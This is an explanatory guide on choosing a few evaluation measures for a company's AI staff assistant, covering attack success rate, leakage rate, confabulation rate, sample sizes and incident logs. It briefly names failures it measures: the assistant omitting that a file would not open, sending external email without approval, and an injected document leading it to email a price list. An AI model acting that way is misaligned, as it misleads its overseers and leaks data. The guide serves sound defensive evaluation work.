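| Knowledge | Factuality | 7 false answers to 200 questions |
| Knowledge | Groundedness | 12 unsupported answers to 200 questions |
| Knowledge | Relevance | 4.4 out of 5 |
| Knowledge | Coherence | 4.8 out of 5 |
| Knowledge | Tonality | 4.6 out of 5 |
| Robustness | Consistency when users reword a prompt | 0.87 |
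| Robustness | Drift | Low |
| Robustness | Source attribution | 10 wrong sources in answers to 200 questions |
| Robustness | Hallucination | 12 false or unsupported answers to 200 questions |
| Alignment | Alignment with intended goals | High |
| Bias | Capability fairness across languages | French slightly worse than English |

The company can shorten this list with five questions that apply the three tests of a good metric. It should start with the questions that take the least work to answer, so that it doesn't work out a sample size for a measure no one would use.

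### Whose decision would a result change?

For each candidate measure, the company asks a named manager what she would do if the result got much worse. If she would do nothing, the company drops the measure.

The number of tokens comes off the list because no security decision depends on it, though the finance department needs it to check the supplier's bill. The number of guardrail policies also comes off, because 40 rules aren't necessarily safer than 34. According to OWASP, governance metrics are meant to "communicate the AI Red Team's overall value realization to the company". They may help the red team defend its budget, but they don't show directors whether the assistant is safe.

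This step also removes coherence and tonality. The head of communications would act on a complaint about a particular email, but not on a drop in the average tone score from 4.6 to 4.4. The number of tests completed stays on the list for now, because the head of security would hire more testers if it fell.

These conversations can also reveal a missing measure. When the company asks the personnel director what would make her disconnect the personnel folder, she says that a leaked salary would. OWASP's guide lists data leakage as a key risk, but its appendix has no leakage rate. OWASP's later criteria for choosing a red-teaming supplier include the severity of leaks, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. The company adds a leakage rate to its list.

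*CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real use, starts similarly. Evaluators ask the people affected what matters to them, then name the specific risk or behaviour those people need evidence about before they can decide about deployment.

### Can anyone write down the numerator, denominator and judge?

Drift fails this question because the guide describes it as change in performance or behaviour over time, which a tester can't count. Any other measure will show drift if the company repeats it every month.

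"Alignment with intended goals" would also fail, but the company can rewrite it as two failures that a reviewer can count. One is an email the assistant sends outside the company without approval. The other is a report in which the assistant doesn't mention that a file wouldn't open.

The guide's three entries for groundedness define it differently. Under the first, a response is grounded if "facts or context" support it. The second requires support from both the context and established knowledge, and the third mentions only the context. An answer that matches an outdated handbook passes under the first and third definitions but fails under the second. The company therefore specifies in its definition that reviewers check answers against the document currently in force.

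The guide defines attack success rate as a percentage of adversarial inputs. The company instead uses a percentage of attack goals, with a stated number of attempts, because otherwise a tester who tried each goal more often would change the denominator.

### Can an affordable sample detect the change that matters?

Suppose the leakage rate is 2%, and the company wants to know if an update has doubled it to 4%. It wants to run enough trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

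With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as a change. To exceed that line 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates and each version gets n trials, the standard error of the difference is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n). Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

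n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For 2% and 4%, this is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 trials per version. With 300 trials per version, the company would notice the doubling about 30% of the time.

| Change to detect | Trials per version | Staff time at three minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 57 hours |
| 2% to 6% | 370 | 19 hours |
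| 6% to 12% | 350 | 18 hours |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 10 hours |

The leakage rate passes this question because a program can search replies for a planted record. At 20 cents each, 1,140 trials cost $228. People have to check answers for confabulation, so the company settles for detecting a rise in the confabulation rate from 6% to 12%. For that, 400 questions a quarter are enough.

Like the rule of three, the formula assumes independent trials. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the company would need about 2,170 attempts. Running the same attempts on both versions usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty between attempts then affect both versions alike.

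Capability fairness across languages fails as a measure because the company gets too few questions in French. To tell a 6% error rate in English from a 12% rate in French, the company would need about 350 questions in each language. Its staff ask only 40 a month in French, so collecting enough would take almost nine months.

### Does another measure already move with it?

Groundedness and hallucination have the same result on the dashboard because reviewers counted the same twelve answers twice. Seven are false, and five are true but cite a document that doesn't support them. The ten source errors are those five answers plus five of the false ones. In the other two false answers, the assistant misread the right document. One review of 200 questions therefore covers four of the candidates, and the company can report a single confabulation rate.

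Reviewers can't use the handbook to check an answer about the legal minimum for leave. The part of factuality that covers false answers on matters outside the files therefore remains a separate candidate.

The company drops consistency under rewording because when two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and reviewers will count the wrong answer if it is in the sample. It also drops relevance because an answer that misses the point counts as an uncompleted task, and the company already records the share of tasks completed alongside its attack results.

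A past correlation between two measures is weak grounds for dropping one, since they may stop moving together. A better test is whether the same change to the system would fix both kinds of failure. The attack success rate and the leakage rate overlap, since an injected document that makes the assistant email a price list is both a successful attack and a leak. But the company keeps both measures because stricter access rules would stop a trainee from reading salaries without stopping an attacker who works through the account of someone entitled to read them.

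### Can it improve while harm does not fall?

The detection rate can rise without any fall in the number of successful attacks. In October the filter flagged and stopped 240 of the 300 attacks. Of the other 60, the assistant ignored 48 and obeyed 12. If engineers taught the filter to recognise 45 of the 48 ignored attacks, the detection rate would rise from 80% to 95%, but 12 attacks would still succeed.

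The number of tests completed has the same fault, because the red team can raise it by repeating easy tests. The head of security can still use it to check that testing takes place, as long as nobody makes it a target.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft applies this to AI evaluation and warns that a system tuned to a benchmark may not do well in the real world, according to Marks's *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026).

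An assistant that refused every request would score perfectly even on the measures that remain after this question. The company therefore reports the share of legitimate tasks completed alongside its chosen measures, and the abstention rate alongside the confabulation rate.

### Ranking the survivors by likelihood and impact

Six candidates remain, which is more than the company can measure well. Schroeder and colleagues recommend giving priority to controls or systems where an incident is more likely or would do more damage. They point out that neither likelihood nor impact alone shows how important a measure is.

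A company could score frequency and cost from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, but such scores have no meaning outside the scale. Rough estimates of the actual frequency and cost are easier to challenge.

| Failure | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text gets confidential data out | 0.2 | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Staff see a closed document | 6 | $8,000 | $48,000 |
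| Wrong or unsupported answer from the files | 600 | $40 | $24,000 |
| External email goes out without approval | 40 | $500 | $20,000 |
| Assistant doesn't mention a missing file | 12 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| False answer on a matter outside the files | 10 | $600 | $6,000 |

The company measures the first four as attack success rate, leakage rate, confabulation rate and adherence rate. Injection would have ranked last by frequency alone, and wrong answers would have ranked last by cost per event.

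The estimate for injection is the least certain. If a successful attack came once in fifty years instead of once in five, the expected cost of injection would be $8,000 a year and it would drop to fifth place. The company might keep the measure anyway, because a single loss of $400,000 could do more lasting harm than many small ones. Schroeder and colleagues also warn of recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to recent events. A manager who has just read about a break-in elsewhere may greatly overestimate the likelihood of injection.

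The guide suggests combining these estimates with the organisation's goals and existing controls in a "weighing scale", but it doesn't prescribe the weights. Existing controls can change the result. For example, if the mail server blocked any external email without a recorded approval, that failure could hardly occur, and missing files would take its place among the four.

Some of the estimates may already be in the company's risk register, a list of risks that usually records how likely and how serious each one is. The draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) recommends using technology risk registers as input to the risk profile of the whole enterprise. If the company uses the same estimates in the register and the profile, directors can compare the assistant's risks with the company's other risks.

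### Starting from objectives

Under the TEVV-Athlon framework, an organisation would reach a short list by stating its objectives first and then deciding what to measure, rather than by cutting down a long list. Marks, a risk adviser, lists the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The framework provides no standard list of tests that every system must pass.

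In NIST's terms, the resulting assessment puts a system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to the concepts of interest. For the company, one such concept might be whether staff can see documents they aren't entitled to read.

Starting from objectives makes it harder to overlook a failure. The company noticed that it had no leakage rate only because it talked to the personnel director, and a team that just crossed items off OWASP's list would have missed this. The five questions are more useful to a company that already has a crowded dashboard and has to justify each removal. Answering them also requires the company to check sample size and duplication before it pays for a test.

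The five questions end once the company has chosen its measures, but the framework's last stage covers what to ask afterwards. Marks advises managers to ask what the evaluation was meant to teach them, why they chose those measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what nobody tested. The last question matters most when a supplier sends test results for a product that the company plans to use in a different way.

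### A documentation sheet for each measure

Schroeder and colleagues suggest recording each measure on a standard sheet, so that different people can collect it the same way. The sheet has twelve fields, including the goal, the scope, the data source and the reporting format. It has no field for what happens if the result misses the target, so the company adds one.

| | Attack success rate | Leakage rate | Confabulation rate | Adherence rate |
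|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Severe goals achieved within ten attempts / severe goals tested | Attempts that show a planted record to someone not entitled to see it / all attempts | Wrong or unsupported answers / all questions sampled | External emails approved before sending / all external emails sent |
| Target | 0 of 60 | At most 11 of 1,140 (1%) | At most 24 of 400 (6%) | 100% |
| Frequency | Every six months and before the assistant gets a new tool | Monthly and after every update | Quarterly | Every email, with a monthly report |
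| Owner | Head of security | Data protection officer | Personnel director | Sales director |
| Collector | Outside testers | Security engineer | Two trained reviewers | Program that reads the mail and approval logs |
| Action if missed | Disconnect the tool that the attack used until a new test succeeds | Disconnect the affected folder the same day | On the affected subjects, show the handbook passage instead of an answer | Suspend external email until the mail server enforces approval |

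The targets come from the decisions the company has to make. It expects about 600 requests a year that involve closed documents, so a leakage rate of 1% means about six leaks a year, the most the data protection officer will accept. Staff ask 10,000 questions a year, so a 6% rate of wrong or unsupported answers means 600 such answers.

A target also has to allow for chance. The test misses the target if it finds 12 or more leaks in 1,140 attempts. That would happen only about 1.4% of the time if the true leakage rate were 0.5%, nearly half the time if it were exactly 1%, and more than 99% of the time if it were 2%. The company should therefore choose an action that would be acceptable after a false alarm, such as disconnecting one folder for a day, and repeat the test before doing anything more drastic.

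Schroeder and colleagues recommend that, where possible, different people collect and own the data. An engineer who tuned the filter has a reason to count a doubtful attack as failed. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 2* (2024) advises making each person responsible for as few measures as possible, so that they have time to fix the problems found. Each of the company's four measures therefore has a different owner.

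Agreeing in advance on how to respond to a bad result prevents an argument later, when the owner may be tempted to explain the result away. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a framework for continuous checks on AI agents, automatically records an exception and creates an obligation to repair the affected part of the system when a success rate falls below its threshold.

### Three ways to drop a measure

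The company drops a measure in one of three ways: by taking it out of the directors' report, by no longer testing it routinely, or by no longer collecting the data at all.

| Dropped from | Candidates | What still happens |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' report | Detection rate; tests completed; guardrail policies; source errors; unreported missing files | Engineers and the head of security see them every month |
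| Routine testing | Fairness across languages; answers on matters outside the files; consistency under rewording; tonality | The company tests them before a launch, once a year or after a complaint |
| Collection altogether | Coherence; relevance; drift; a separate hallucination score | Nothing |

The security team also stops recording tokens, but the finance department still does.

For the directors' report, NIST suggests asking which measures describe risk more precisely, prompt necessary action, deliver insight most effectively and will be best understood by the recipient. Directors would misunderstand the detection rate, because 95% sounds safe. Engineers still need it to see which attacks get past the filter, where the model has to ignore them.

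Stopping collection is the hardest step to reverse. If the company stops scoring coherence in December and wants a trend in June, it can reconstruct the missing scores only if it kept the replies. It is safer to remove a measure from the report first and stop collecting it a year later if nobody has asked for it.

There are also reasons to stop collecting some measures. A program that scores every reply for coherence may store a second copy of confidential conversations, and NIST recommends protecting measurement data at the same level as the system itself. Deleting that copy reduces the data that could leak. Collection also takes staff time, and Schroeder and colleagues would rather staff spent most of their time correcting problems.

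### Rare and severe failures

The most serious objection to a short list is that all four measures can look good even when a disaster is likely. Suppose a severe leak happens once in 10,000 tasks. The company's monthly leakage test, with 1,140 attempts, has only an 11% chance of producing one, but an assistant that performs 50,000 tasks a year would cause about five a year. By the rule of three, the company would need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out such a rate, so adding a fifth measure from a test of similar size wouldn't help.

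Some failures also escape all four measures. Suppose a buyer asks the assistant to reply to a supplier, reads the draft and approves it. Further down, the email quotes an old conversation that contains a competitor's prices. Three of the measures record no failure because no attacker was involved, the assistant's answer was accurate and the log contains an approval. The fourth, the leakage test, misses the leak because it relies on planted records and that conversation contained none.

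The company therefore keeps an incident log alongside the four measures. Each entry describes what happened, who was affected, how someone noticed and what the company changed. The log should include near misses, such as an email that the outgoing filter stopped. Directors should read the severe entries in full instead of a monthly count, because the count would also fall if staff stopped reporting incidents.

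NIST recommends checking, after any event with a large impact, which existing measures could have predicted it and which missing ones would have made the risk more visible. None of the existing measures could have predicted the incident with the competitor's prices. The company might improve its leakage test, without adding a fifth measure, by planting records in old email conversations and including replies to suppliers.

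Written findings from red-teaming serve a similar purpose for failures that haven't happened yet. A finding should describe each step of the attack, the damage it could do and whether anyone has repaired the weakness. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's criteria for suppliers make human verification of severe findings a core expectation and emphasize that results must be reproducible. Once engineers have repaired a weakness, the company can add the attack to the fixed set it runs after every update.

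*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends pairing red-teaming with other testing and extending it beyond single automated prompts to realistic use over longer periods. NIST (2025) combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in a pilot evaluation called ARIA, and collected expert judgements and the impressions of the people who tried the systems. A company can do a small version of this by having a few staff use a new release for a week and write down anything that worries them.

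A rare failure may still do harm before the company finds it, so for the worst cases, limits on what the assistant can access and send matter more than any test result.

### When four is too few

Four measures suit this assistant because it has four costly kinds of failure and a small testing budget. A company that has just launched its first assistant may need more for a while. NIST says a larger pool of measures can help early on, because the organisation doesn't yet know which will give the most useful feedback. The company could track ten measures for two quarters, then answer the five questions from real results instead of guesses.

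A new ability may also require a new measure. If the assistant starts paying invoices, the finance director will need to know how often it pays the wrong amount or the wrong supplier. Adding those errors to the adherence rate would hide them among thousands of correctly approved emails. The company should add a measure whenever a different person is responsible for a failure and it calls for a different action from the failures already measured.

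If the company ran several systems, four measures for all of them would be too few. A leakage rate averaged over the staff assistant and a customer chatbot could stay the same while one improved and the other got worse. Each system would need its own short list, and the company could choose to show its directors only the results that missed their targets.

Laws and contracts can require measures that the ranking would have dropped. A system that screens job applicants, for example, needs measures of unequal treatment. OWASP's appendix includes several, such as disparate impact, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. If the system shortlists 18 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.6. The company would have to investigate that gap even if the system resisted every attack and leaked no data.
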